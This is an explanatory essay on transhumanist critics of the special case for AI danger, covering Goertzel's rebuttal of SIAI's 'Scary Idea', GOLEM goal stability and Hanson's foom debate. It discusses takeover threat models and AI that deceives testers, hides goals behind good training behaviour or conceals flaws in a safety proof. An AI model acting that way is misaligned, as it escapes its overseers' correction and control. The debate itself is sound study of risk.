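# Transhumanist and singularitarian critics of the special case for AI danger

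## Who these critics are and what they reject

Transhumanism is the view that people should use science and technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. It became an organised movement in the United States around 1990. Many of its members expected and welcomed machines more intelligent than people. The best-known campaign against building such machines came out of the same circle. Its leading figure, the self-taught theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, began his career trying to bring about superhuman AI as quickly as he could, and now argues that superhuman AI built with methods like today's will kill everyone.

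Many of his old associates did not follow him. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Max More have all taken superhuman AI seriously for decades, but they reject the claim that AI, alone among technologies, must wait until someone can show that it is safe. We call that claim the AI exception because the people who make it otherwise favour fast technological progress, often faster than governments allow.

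### Extropians and singularitarians

The organised movement grew out of the magazine *Extropy*. More studied at Oxford in the 1980s and, according to a profile in The Observer (1995), became the first person in Europe to sign up with the American firm Alcor for cryonic suspension, the freezing of a body after death in the hope that later medicine can revive it. He then moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate and met Tom Bell, who wrote as Tom Morrow. According to the dates in Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*, More launched *Extropy* in 1988, he and Bell founded the Extropy Institute in 1990, and the institute opened its e-mail list in 1991. The name is a play on entropy, and Extropians want more extropy, by which they mean order, intelligence and growth.

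In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) presented extropianism as one "brand" of transhumanism. Its politics set it apart from the others. In an earlier version, More (1996) praised the free market as a spontaneous order and denied that any group of experts could understand and control a whole society. He favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies" so long as caution did not stifle progress. He included artificial intelligence in a long list of welcome technologies, between fast electronic communications and neuroscience, and gave no separate warning about it.

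Members of the Extropians list often argued about the "singularity", a term the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge used for the point at which machines surpass human intelligence and prediction breaks down. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to comment on the idea, including More, Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and the discussion moved to the list for two weeks that September. Finney (1998) quoted Hanson there as noting that he and More had both disputed Vinge's timing. On 11 September Yudkowsky (1998) was arguing with Hanson about whether such discussions could make progress. The two were still arguing ten years later, in the exchange that became *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

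In early 1999, Yudkowsky was still a teenager and wanted less talk. *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999) announced a separate mailing list for people who meant to bring the singularity about "as fast as possible", and named the Extropians list as its parent. Someone else had coined "singularitarian" for a person who believed a singularity was coming. Yudkowsky narrowed it to a person who thinks creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works towards it. That September he asked the Extropians list how to found an institute.

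According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on the Timelines wiki, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two backers, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) in July 2000, and it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In a 2001 announcement carried by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, SIAI said its long-term purpose was to build the first "seed AI", a program able to redesign itself into something beyond human intelligence.

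Goertzel was trying to build much the same thing at his New York company, Webmind. In *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel (2025) recalls that Yudkowsky visited him in 2000, urged him to slow down and think about safety, and also showed him a new programming language meant for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do the full range of human mental work. Goertzel's 2005 book *Artificial General Intelligence*, which popularised the term, has a chapter by Yudkowsky. From 2007 to 2010 Goertzel was director of research at SIAI, the organisation that made the case for the exception, so the critics knew that case well.

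### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky started from a strong form of ordinary technological optimism. In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), he recalls his father saying that the present system would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry. He cites an estimate that slow US drug approval prevents about 5,000 casualties a year but causes at least 20,000, and perhaps 120,000, by delaying good medicines. He concluded from such figures that the victims of excessive caution are many and hard to see, and he has never disowned that conclusion.

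Yudkowsky's first doubts concerned nanotechnology, the engineering of matter atom by atom. In 1997 or 1998 he noticed fellow enthusiasts claiming that defence against nanotechnological weapons would be easy. He thought this foolish, and realised for the first time that the survival of intelligent life was at stake. He concluded that AI had to be developed quickly, before nanotechnology, because an AI, unlike a weapon, could at least have a conscience. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) set 2010 as the target date and thought 2005 would be better.

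He also argued against holding back any technology, including nanotechnology, which he feared. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) made much of the case that his critics now make to him. He held that a ban in the democracies would hand nanotechnology to rogue states and terrorists, and that fear would spread, so a law against nanotechnology would soon lead to a law against AI. For every enthusiast who thought one technology would save the world and another would destroy it, he argued, there was probably someone who thought the reverse, and they would do better not to sabotage each other. He also objected that delay would condemn living people to die of old age. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he wanted them to stay alive. Even if superintelligence were certain to exterminate humanity, he wrote, dying to create something better might still be a goal that everyone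 could share.

In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI says that its founders wanted to accelerate AI development because they assumed that greater-than-human intelligence entailed greater-than-human morality. By 2001, Yudkowsky had begun to treat that morality as something engineers might have to secure, but he still pushed ahead with AI development. He called the goal Friendly AI, meaning an AI designed from the start to keep goals that are good for humans.

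The break came in late 2002. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes how he looked back at his AI designs of 1997 and saw that, had they worked, they would have killed him and everyone else. His careful arguments for going ahead without full knowledge had seemed good, but they would not have changed the outcome. Being the most responsible team in the race would not have helped either, because that team can still fail. As he put it, "Nature was allowed to kill me." From then on, his rule was not to proceed until he knew positively that it was safe.

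That rule at first bound only Yudkowsky's own project and those he could persuade. When Horgan interviewed him in 2016 for *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he doubted that any law he could reasonably decree would delay AI for long. MIRI made an international halt its main aim only in 2023, when its leaders had lost hope of a technical solution in time and found the public more receptive than they had expected. Until then, critics were mostly answering a demand that researchers prove their designs safe. They are now answering a demand that governments stop the research, and an argument against one demand does not automatically work against the other.

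### The argument for an exception

Yudkowsky's answers to Horgan contain the whole case, which depends on four claims.

The special case for AI danger begins with speed, because an AI that can do the work of AI researchers can work on itself. Vinge's essay on the singularity, reprinted as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who predicted that an "ultraintelligent machine" would design even better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky states the idea with a multiplier, k. Suppose an improvement of size δ makes the AI clever enough to find a further improvement of size kδ, and so on. If k stays below 1, the gains shrink and their total never exceeds δ/(1−k), which is twice the first gain when k is 0.5. If k stays above 1, the gains grow, and with k at 1.5 the tenth is about 38 times the first. Which case applies to real AI is an empirical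 question, and in 2016 Yudkowsky had only indirect evidence to offer. For example, computer chess had not shown diminishing returns past the human level, and human ancestors had not needed vastly larger brains than chimpanzees.

A hard takeoff is a very fast rise from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI. In principle, it could happen across a whole economy at once. Hanson chiefly disputes a narrower prediction, nicknamed "foom", that it will happen inside one small project, which then outgrows the rest of the world combined.

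Speed would be welcome if the result were benevolent, but according to the orthogonality thesis, any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Yudkowsky asks Horgan to picture a vast space of possible minds in which all the humans who ever lived make up one tiny dot. Somewhere else in that space is a machine whose only goal is to produce paperclips. More intelligence would not correct this goal, because the machine already chooses its actions well by the only standard it has. On this view, most such goals are bad for people because matter and energy are useful for nearly all of them, and people are made of matter. Yudkowsky does, however, expect "partial but not total convergence" on the pursuit of resources. The argument also leaves out a point Goertzel has pressed since the SIAI days, that engineers do not pick minds at random.

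The third claim is that human values are very hard to write down, or to instil in a machine in a form that lasts while it rewrites itself. Yudkowsky adds that even a goal system slightly different from human values may lead to a future worthless to humans, an idea known as the fragility of value. A standard example is an AI that gets everything right except the human taste for variety, and so fills the universe with one excellent moment, endlessly repeated.

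The last part of the argument is that the builders get no second try. People can repair a faulty machine that is weaker than they are, but not one that is strong enough to stop them and has reason to, so the builders have to get its goals right before it becomes that strong. According to Yudkowsky, bargaining fails at the same point, because a machine that can take people apart for raw material gains nothing from their cooperation.

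Yudkowsky told Horgan that worry about AI would be unnecessary if there were no intelligence explosion, if the techniques engineers develop for controlling weaker AIs also worked on stronger ones, or if the nature of morality guaranteed that every sufficiently advanced mind would be good. He thinks each of these is unlikely, but it is reasonable to dispute his view, and most of the critics argue for one of them.

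The number of claims in the argument also matters. If each of the four had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, all four together would have a chance of about 41 per cent. That is well short of the certainty implied by "everyone dies", but it is still far more risk than anyone would accept from a vaccine or a power station. A critic who only weakens one or two of the claims has therefore not yet refuted the case for treating AI as an exception.

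Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares welcome other risky technologies but hold that AI must wait. On the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer no to the question "Are you anti-technology?" They support nuclear energy, cryonics, the enhancement of human intelligence, and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. They would even applaud London's coal-burning industrialisation, despite the lung cancer it caused, because it brought prosperity. They write that AI is different because of the scope of the risk. Inventors may risk their own lives, and perhaps those of informed customers, but nobody may risk the whole species. The usual defence of technology assumes that survivors can learn from a disaster, and extinction would leave no survivors. MIRI would still consider it an enormous tragedy if superintelligence were never built, and suggests enhancing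 human minds or copying them into software in the meantime.

The scope of the possible harm is not enough to justify treating AI as a special case, though. In 2000, Yudkowsky believed that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, and he still opposed regulating it. If AI deserves different treatment, the reason must also involve the likelihood of disaster, so the argument depends on the four claims above.

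### What a critic may deny

The critics in this tradition reject the AI exception, but hardly any of them think AI is safe. Goertzel grants that nobody can know that AGI will not lead to human extinction. Giulio Prisco, a transhumanist writer who places himself in the "hardline pro-AI camp", concedes in a comment on Goertzel's essay that even a well-raised AI might turn out to be a psychopath, though he adds that the same is true of children.

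A more common position is that AI is dangerous in the way other powerful technologies are. On this view, it will cause accidents, put people out of work and arm criminals, and societies will cope as they have before, by noticing problems and correcting them. Hanson's doubts about a local intelligence explosion lead to this position, as does much of Goertzel's case, since he thinks no one has ever given a good argument that extinction is probable rather than just possible.

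A critic can also accept that AI poses a danger unlike any other and still oppose holding it back, because restraint would do more harm than it prevented or would fail to restrain the right people. More applies this reasoning to ageing. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports that when he, Yudkowsky and two other veterans of the list met online in January 2026, More stressed that everyone alive is already dying and that AGI could help. Goertzel worries that alarm will drive development underground or leave it in the hands of a small elite.

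One person can hold several of these views, as Goertzel plainly does, but each has to be judged on different evidence. If a laboratory catches its AI deceiving its testers, that is strong evidence against the view that AI is harmless. It has little bearing on Hanson's point about whether one project can outpace all the others. To answer More, one would have to know how many people would die because of a delay and whether the delay would work.

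## Ben Goertzel: why a dangerous possibility is not a likely outcome

Ben Goertzel has spent most of his career trying to build AGI, so people who say that building it would kill everyone are talking about his work. He has known their argument since Yudkowsky's visit in 2000. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, recalls that SIAI and his company Novamente gave OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, its first funding in 2008. OpenCog was also the only research he directed as SIAI's director of research. He gave up the title after SIAI decided that OpenCog no longer fitted its aims, but stayed on as an adviser. In 2025 Goertzel dated his time at SIAI to the early 2000s, but his 2010 account is more likely to have the dates right.

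Goertzel wrote the 2010 post in reply to hostile comments. He had written on his blog about his AGI project, and readers who followed SIAI told him they hoped it would fail so that he would not kill everybody. One wrote that anyone who went ahead without being 100 per cent sure of safety was "committing the Holocaust". Others e-mailed him to ask what he thought of SIAI's position. He answered on 29 October, and the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) republished the post in full.

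### The four premises

By the "Scary Idea" Goertzel means the claim that progress towards advanced AGI, without a design that someone has proved safe, is highly likely to end the human race against its will. He accepts a good deal that lies close to it. AGI could wipe out humanity, he writes, and so could nanotechnology, biotechnology and narrower kinds of AI. He objects to "highly likely". He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear argument for it, so he put one together from what SIAI people had told him over the years. It has four premises:

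- A mind picked at random from the space of all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to people.
- Human values are fragile as well as complex, so an AGI with roughly human values would probably soon lose its respect for the real ones.
- A hard takeoff is fairly likely once an AGI reaches a certain level, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
- Unless it starts from a provably Friendly design, a hard takeoff will very probably produce a system that does not respect people's right to exist.

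Goertzel grants that the conclusion makes sense if one accepts the premises. He finds the claim about random minds fairly plausible, though he wonders whether a broad enough intelligence tends to feel some connection with other beings, and is no surer of this than of the opposite.

Goertzel's main objection to the argument about random minds is that nobody proposes to build one. He made it most fully in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), a written exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, then SIAI's executive director. In it he describes a class that he and his father taught at Rutgers University in 2010. Anna Salamon of SIAI came as a guest and, as Goertzel remembers it, told the students that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she said that the odds of a random mind being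 friendly were effectively zero. He replied that he wanted to build a mind with friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like design, raise it in a caring way and bring it into society. Salamon then fell back on saying that some risk remained, and that with such high stakes it was better to be safe than sorry. Goertzel says he had much the same conversation with five other people from SIAI, including Yudkowsky.

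Goertzel is right that the random-mind argument does not apply to his project. Almost every random string of letters is gibberish, but that is no evidence that the next published book will be, because writers don't choose letters at random. However, almost every random change to a working computer program breaks it, so a small error in an AI's design could still be serious. The likelihood of a bad outcome depends on how accurately engineers can build what they intend, and on how closely an AI's values must match human ones.

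Goertzel doubts that human values are particularly fragile, because they have changed over the centuries and already take many forms. Readers discussed this on LessWrong, the site that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, in the thread *Ben Goertzel: The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). One pointed out that human values took generations to change, while an AGI might change its own in weeks. Another thought Goertzel had misdescribed the worry. This reader saw the main difficulty as getting roughly human values into a machine in the first place, and thought most AGI programmers underestimated it. Goertzel calls human value "nebulous and fuzzy and ever-shifting", something people grasp through practice and empathy more than in words, which the same reader took as a reason to be more careful.

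I think the readers have the stronger argument. Human cultures differ a great deal, but the people in them all have human brains, so we can infer little from that variety about a machine that has learned its values from outside. Goertzel's answer works only if teaching a machine values succeeds where writing them down would fail.

Goertzel thinks a hard takeoff is possible but does not know how to estimate the odds. He considers one very unlikely before some AGI has obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expects progress to that point to be fairly gradual. He also has no strong sense of how often a takeoff from an apparently friendly AGI would end well, and suspects this depends on features of the system that researchers will discover by experimenting with early AGIs. One LessWrong reader summed up his refutations as "I don't know for sure, but I don't think it's likely". That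 summary is roughly accurate, and such uncertainty is nearly enough for Goertzel's purpose because he only has to show that nobody else knows either.

### From premises to a probability

Goertzel gives no numbers of his own, but an invented example shows why the step from "possible" to "almost certain" needs so much support. Suppose a reader gives the random-mind premise a 70 per cent chance of being true, fragile values 40 per cent, a hard takeoff 50 per cent and a bad outcome 50 per cent. If the argument needs all four premises and they are independent, the chance that it succeeds is 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 7 per cent. For that chance to reach 90 per cent, the reader would have to be about 97 per cent sure of every premise.

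An advocate can fairly answer that the premises are not independent. If human values are fragile, a takeoff that starts from nearly correct values is much more likely to end badly. Raising the last figure from 50 to 90 per cent to reflect this increases the product from 7 to about 13 per cent.

There is a bigger problem with multiplying all four. Random minds and fragile values are separate reasons for expecting an AGI with bad goals, and one of them may be enough. On the reader's original figures, the chance that at least one holds is 82 per cent. Multiplying that by 50 per cent for the takeoff and 90 per cent for the bad outcome gives about 37 per cent. The same opinions about minds, values and takeoffs gave 7 per cent when all four were multiplied. Goertzel can fairly say that neither figure means "almost sure", but he has not shown that the right one is small.

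Even a small risk of extinction might be too much. A reader in the LessWrong thread scored successful AGI at +1, the end of humanity at −1,000,000 and stopping to work on safety theory at 0. With a 1 per cent chance of extinction, going ahead has an expected value of about −9,999. For someone who is 99 per cent sure that the Scary Idea is wrong, and would otherwise see no danger, the expected value is still about −99.

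Another reader compared the argument to Pascal's wager, which holds that even a slight chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. A third replied that 1 per cent is too large for that comparison, because things with a 1 per cent chance happen quite often. Someone else thought the estimate was a hundred to a thousand times too high. Lowering it that much would not change the result, because under these scores going ahead is a bad bet whenever the chance of extinction exceeds about one in a million. The result comes almost entirely from counting extinction as a million times worse than success is good.

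The assumption that stopping carries zero risk is harder to defend. It requires that nobody else builds a dangerous AGI if Goertzel stops, and several readers saw that this could easily be false. Suppose a careful team has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction and a careless rival has a 3 per cent chance. If the rival would finish first once the careful team stopped, stopping would triple the risk. This is a good argument against asking individual researchers to hold back, as SIAI's followers did in 2010. It is much weaker against a halt that also binds the rival.

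Goertzel worried far more about "nasty humans" using early AGIs for mass destruction than about hard takeoffs. He also conceded that such people might hastily create a superhuman AGI that did bad things of its own accord, which one reader thought sounded a lot like the Scary Idea. Another reader saw a practical difference between the two dangers. People can build a machine that is dangerous in the wrong hands and police who uses it, but that plan fails if the machine's mere existence might destroy the world.

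### Could anyone prove an AGI safe?

SIAI's alternative in 2010 was to find a design and prove it safe before anyone built it. Goertzel doubted that this was possible. He pointed out that a mathematical proof applies to the real world only under assumptions, and that SIAI seldom explained which assumptions it meant or who would have to find them reasonable.

His first example is physics. A proof about a computer in the mathematical sense applies to a physical machine only if we also assume some laws of physics, and physicists have sometimes revised those radically. He adds that no proof can rule out aliens who are waiting for humanity to reach an IQ of 333 before they swoop down and eat us. This seems to me the weakest part of his case. Bridges designed with Newton's physics still stood after Einstein's replaced it, and a proof that failed only if such aliens existed would still be well worth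 having.

Goertzel's argument about defining safety is stronger. Even if a mathematician proved that a certain kind of AGI would always pursue some goal, G, somebody would still have to turn "friendly to humans" into G, and people cannot state precisely what they mean by that phrase. Yudkowsky had suggested that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought better, an idea he called Coherent Extrapolated Volition. Goertzel thought this was great science fiction and quite infeasible. He had an alternative, Coherent Aggregated Volition, but admitted that he could not guarantee or neatly formalise that either.

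Goertzel's last reason is unpredictability. He strongly suspects that, with a realistic amount of computing power, high intelligence requires a system that nobody can fully predict, including its makers. With unlimited computing power, a designer could have the machine check every consequence of every change to itself.

Goertzel knew from his own attempts how difficult it is to deal with "goal drift", the danger that an AI's goals will shift as it keeps rewriting itself. When he announced a paper on the subject, he warned readers not to mistake its equations for a proof (Goertzel 2008). His more developed answer was GOLEM (Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture), a kind of shell that engineers could put around another AGI program. He wants GOLEM to have "steadfastness", which *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) defines as a system keeping its initial goals while becoming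 radically more intelligent.

GOLEM is, roughly, a system that keeps a record of its history and searches for better versions of the program that controls its actions. For each candidate, a probability estimator predicts which future worlds would follow if that version took over. A goal evaluator scores those worlds by the original goal, and a tester uses the scores to judge the candidate. The system adopts the candidate only if it does better than the current program. A smarter version with different goals should therefore fail the test, because the system still judges it by the original goal.

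GOLEM needs so much computation because, before every change, it has to forecast what a whole new mind would do in the world, and that mind may be cleverer than the one making the forecast. It would also preserve a badly chosen goal as reliably as a good one. Goertzel considers an adaptive version in which experience can change everything, including the evaluator, but this removes the most obvious reason to expect the goal to survive.

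In *GOLEM*, Goertzel (2014) offers only an "informal but careful argument" that the design may work. He told Muehlhauser that it might never be feasible to build, but he still thought it was closer to a provably Friendly AI than anything SIAI had made public. He somewhat doubted the hints he kept hearing that SIAI had made great discoveries it hadn't published.

He has since loosened the aim. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) looks for ways either to keep an AGI's top-level goals fixed or to let them change at a controlled pace. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), which describes his team's current AGI project, uses GOLEM as a simplified picture of a system that can revise its own code. It also quotes what he calls his intuition that if such systems tend towards any particular character, it is more likely to be compassionate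 than megalomaniacal. This intuition is no better supported than those he complains about in others. In *Goals That Grow Back*, Goertzel admits that people have often discussed what happens to a mind's values when it rewrites itself, but have seldom dealt with the question seriously.

Some of his LessWrong critics agreed with him on feasibility. One thought a complete proof was out of reach and as likely to contain errors as the program itself, but still wanted researchers to move in that direction, since there were many options between proving everything and hoping for the best. Another pictured the danger as a U-shaped curve, in which a project with too little rigour ends in disaster and one with too much loses to a less rigorous project.

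Builders have since taken the approach Goertzel expected. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) contrasts the Gödel machine, a theoretical system that changes itself only after proving that the change will help, with practical agents that run on language models. Because such proofs are intractable, the designers of these agents use tests instead. The paper adds that better benchmark scores alone do not establish safety.

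### Build early AGIs and study them

Goertzel agreed with SIAI that AGI ethics was a very important problem, but he did not think theory alone would solve it. He wanted researchers to build early AGIs first, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, video-game characters and robot butlers. They would study both the ethical behavior and the thinking of these systems, and use the results to work towards a theory of both. Humanity would decide what to do next only after that. It might build a superhuman AI, pause because the risks looked too great, or create an "AGI Nanny", a machine to watch over humanity and stop AGI and other technologies from going wrong.

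So Goertzel does not rule out restraint, even restraint that a machine enforces, but he wants the decision to come after the experiments. But elsewhere in the post, as the full text from IEET shows, he insists that the human race will never voluntarily halt technological progress. If he is right, a pause is not really among the choices he offers.

He also saw that the plan fails if the Scary Idea is true, because one of the early AGIs might take off while the researchers were still studying it. The plan depends on a period in which AGIs are advanced enough for people to learn something about machine ethics from them but still too weak to escape control. Goertzel expects such a period because he thinks progress will be gradual.

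Goertzel's readers disagreed about testing. One argued that untested parts of ordinary software nearly always contain bugs, so it was close to insane to expect a self-improving AGI to have none the first time it ran. A sceptic saw this as a reason to test more, and suggested letting the machine fix its own mistakes. The reply was that a machine with a mistake in its goals would not try to fix it. Someone else proposed a compromise in which researchers would keep moderately superhuman AGIs confined, have them design a Friendly architecture, and check the proof themselves before letting any system improve itself freely. That would use Goertzel's method to get what SIAI wanted, provided the confined machines could be trusted not to hide anything in the proof.

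Goertzel still studies AGI ethics by watching what his systems do. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, he writes about OmegaClaw, the first product of the Hyperon project that an ordinary person can chat with. A self-modifying agent named Max had prompted him to write an abstract mathematical paper about honesty in highly intelligent agents. Max applied the paper to its own past behaviour and then modified itself accordingly. This is weak evidence of honesty, because an agent that had merely learned to please its maker might do the same.

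Muehlhauser objected to the nanny proposal. He and Salamon had written that its builders would probably have to make an AI's goals persist through radical self-modification, a problem SIAI considered unsolved. Goertzel replied that they had given no reason for this claim, and that a nanny could be well above human intelligence without being designed to rewrite itself.

Muehlhauser's reason came from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who had argued that advanced AIs would want to improve themselves because a smarter system is better at reaching its goals. Goertzel believed this was true only where separate AIs competed for resources. A commenter on the dialogue replied, I think rightly, that any system that has a goal and can reason about its own future will see that being smarter would help, whether or not it has rivals. But a nanny AI might still lack the access or skill to improve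 itself.

### What SIAI conceded

In 2010, Goertzel named Hanson, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Nick Bostrom as knowledgeable futurists who rejected the Scary Idea. A LessWrong reader asked what he was relying on for Bostrom, and wanted to know whether Bostrom thought that projects like OpenCog would probably end the human race. Someone produced an earlier paper in which Bostrom urged caution about AI, but that didn't settle the question, because Goertzel urged caution too. Nobody in the thread could answer it. By 2025 Goertzel was describing Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as an "anti-AGI work" whose ideas had all appeared earlier in Yudkowsky's writing, so he would be unlikely to claim Bostrom as an ally now.

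Goertzel's complaint that nobody had set out the argument was stronger. In the 2012 dialogue he asked SIAI to repudiate the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was an intuition, and to do so publicly. Michael Anissimov, who worked there, had promised him a systematic argument after the blog post but had not delivered it. Muehlhauser was frustrated too, and said publicly that the view was common at the institute but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He promised to write up whatever he still believed after working through it.

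Muehlhauser offered Goertzel his paper with Salamon, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. It argued that human-level AI before 2100 was a substantial possibility, that an intelligence explosion might well follow, and that an uncontrolled one could destroy everything people value while a controlled one would bring enormous benefits. Goertzel agreed with nearly all of it, calling it "plain vanilla Singularitarianism", and found the claim about uncontrolled explosions almost obvious. He therefore needs to explain why an explosion that began with his own system would probably be controlled, and his explanation is mostly "raise it well".

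Muehlhauser's admission shows that people at SIAI were more confident in 2012 than their published work could justify, though not that they were wrong. One reader commented on the dialogue that the case was simple enough to state in four steps: a takeoff makes the AI overwhelmingly powerful, its goals then become permanent, any error in them is disastrous, and no AI will arrive at human values by itself. Another replied that he knew of no impressive technical argument for the last two steps, and that the argument for permanent goals was also questionable.

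Goertzel and Muehlhauser also disagreed about the orthogonality thesis, which implies that a brilliant machine could have an idiotic goal. Muehlhauser defended the thesis, but Goertzel doubted that there could be such a machine, giving the example of an AI that wants to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so he expected real minds to rely partly on unconscious processes and to drift away from such goals as they interacted with the world. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this, but said that SIAI had none for the opposite view either, even though it paid people to think about these questions full time.

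### Minds that people raise

In 2025 Goertzel replied to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He says that its arguments are mostly old, and so is his main answer, that nobody will choose a mind at random. In his view, people will create "mind children" that start with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans. He says that what they become will depend on their design, who owns them and what work they learn from early on. He wants that ownership spread widely, and he claims that language models already show that intelligence and values are connected.

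By 2025, Goertzel was partly answering an argument that the other side no longer needed. A commenter on his essay noted that the book does not call beneficial AGI impossible. Its thesis concerns superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current technologies", meaning neural networks that engineers train rather than design piece by piece. Such a system can be dangerous even if its mind is not drawn at random, because training selects for good behaviour during training, and many different sets of goals would produce that behaviour.

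Goertzel shares some of this distrust. He thinks language models lack the structure for human-level AGI. He also thinks a system with a narrow aim, such as predicting the next word or making one company rich, is less likely to turn out well than one designed for reflection and moral agency. He says his own approach does not guarantee a good outcome.

How much upbringing can help also depends on what is being raised. The LessWrong readers had argued about this in 2010, using animals as examples. One who had worked with big cats said that people who raise them from birth can form deep bonds with them. Another told him to try it with a Komodo dragon. Goertzel can answer that his team chooses the AI's design as well as its upbringing, but then the design has to be right before the upbringing begins, and he has no proof that it will be.

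Yudkowsky does not have a proof of safety either. He now regards Friendly AI, the project he spent much of his working life on, as a failure. He and Goertzel are closer than they were in 2010 on whether anyone can show in advance, with current methods, that an AGI is safe. Goertzel concludes that builders should stop waiting for a proof, while Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should build AGI. One of Goertzel's LessWrong critics made a similar argument to Yudkowsky's in 2010, writing that anyone who thought a proof of friendliness was probably impossible should not work on AGI at all.

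## Robin Hanson: why one project could not outgrow the world

Unlike Goertzel, Robin Hanson thinks he can estimate the odds of a hard takeoff, at least for the version that worries Yudkowsky most. Hanson did AI research for nine years before he turned to economics, and he has long expected machines to overtake people at nearly every mental task. He also expects them to speed up economic growth enormously, but he denies that this growth will happen inside one small project, in a local explosion or "foom."

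Some people thought Hanson conceded too much. When the e-book of his debate with Yudkowsky came out, an economist writing for Econlib (2013) agreed with him that a superintelligence would arrive gradually and in many places, but was surprised that he found superintelligence plausible at all.

The debate ran from June to December 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog Hanson and Yudkowsky then shared. In their collection of the posts, Hanson writes that both thought that machine intelligence would bring almost unprecedented impact and risk, and that some people should already be working on how to make it friendly. Their largest disagreement was about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1 per cent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10.

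Hanson later described the scenario in his book *The Age of Em*, in a passage reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016). In it, a small team finds a big improvement to the overall design of its AI, which helps the team and the AI find several more. Within days or months, the AI is better at innovating or stealing than the rest of the world combined, and it takes over. To Hanson, this looks like the plot of a comic book about a super-villain.

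### The UberTool business plan

Hanson opened the main part of the debate with an imaginary business plan. A company called UberTool asks a venture capitalist for a few million dollars. It has chosen a set of tools that each help improve the next, with the last helping to improve the first. UberTool may sell some minor patents, but it will keep its main improvements for its own toolmakers until its costs are low enough for it to suddenly dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade the investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

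Tools have always helped people make better tools. Hanson observed that bursts in which tools improve one another usually end quickly, and that no more than three in human history had noticeably changed how fast the world economy grows.

The next day Hanson offered a real case. The engineer Douglas Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a team that worked on this. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. His team was as close as any to UberTool's position, yet its tools did not make it radically productive, even at improving tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

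Hanson doubted that a trip through time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. A useful tool depends on thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use it.

Yudkowsky found the comparison between Engelbart's mouse and a self-improving AI "flabbergasting". The mouse did not change the brains of Engelbart's engineers, while an AI that rewrites itself changes the mind that does the inventing. The UberTool example shows that a loop of improvement is not enough for a takeover, but not how strong the loop would be in a machine that redesigns its own mind.

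### What past growth suggests

Hanson's background in economics led him to look for earlier cases of sudden acceleration. In Hanson (1998), *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, he fitted a model to estimates of world output going back two million years and found that three eras of steady exponential growth described the data well. The table below uses the rounder figures from his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*. Its last row applies the two past speed-ups to today's doubling time.

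| Era | Time to double | Speed-up over the era before |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times |
| The next era, if the pattern holds | about 3 to 13 weeks | 60 to 250 times |

The article itself gives a doubling time of a week to a month for the next era, which is too short if the economy now doubles every 15 years. Hanson probably carried the figure over from his earlier model. In that model, the world is still partway through the change from farming to industry, and industry's own doubling time is 6.3 years, which gives a next doubling time of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. In *AI Risk Again* (2023), he gives a looser estimate, in which the economy doubles every few months or faster after a transition of roughly a decade.

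Most innovations don't show up in this record. Hanson explains that a big improvement in one part of a complex system usually improves the whole only slightly, and the world economy is the most complex system people have made. To change its growth rate, an invention has to relieve a shortage that affects nearly everything. The best candidate is the shortage of human time and attention, since wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so he expects AI to cause the next jump.

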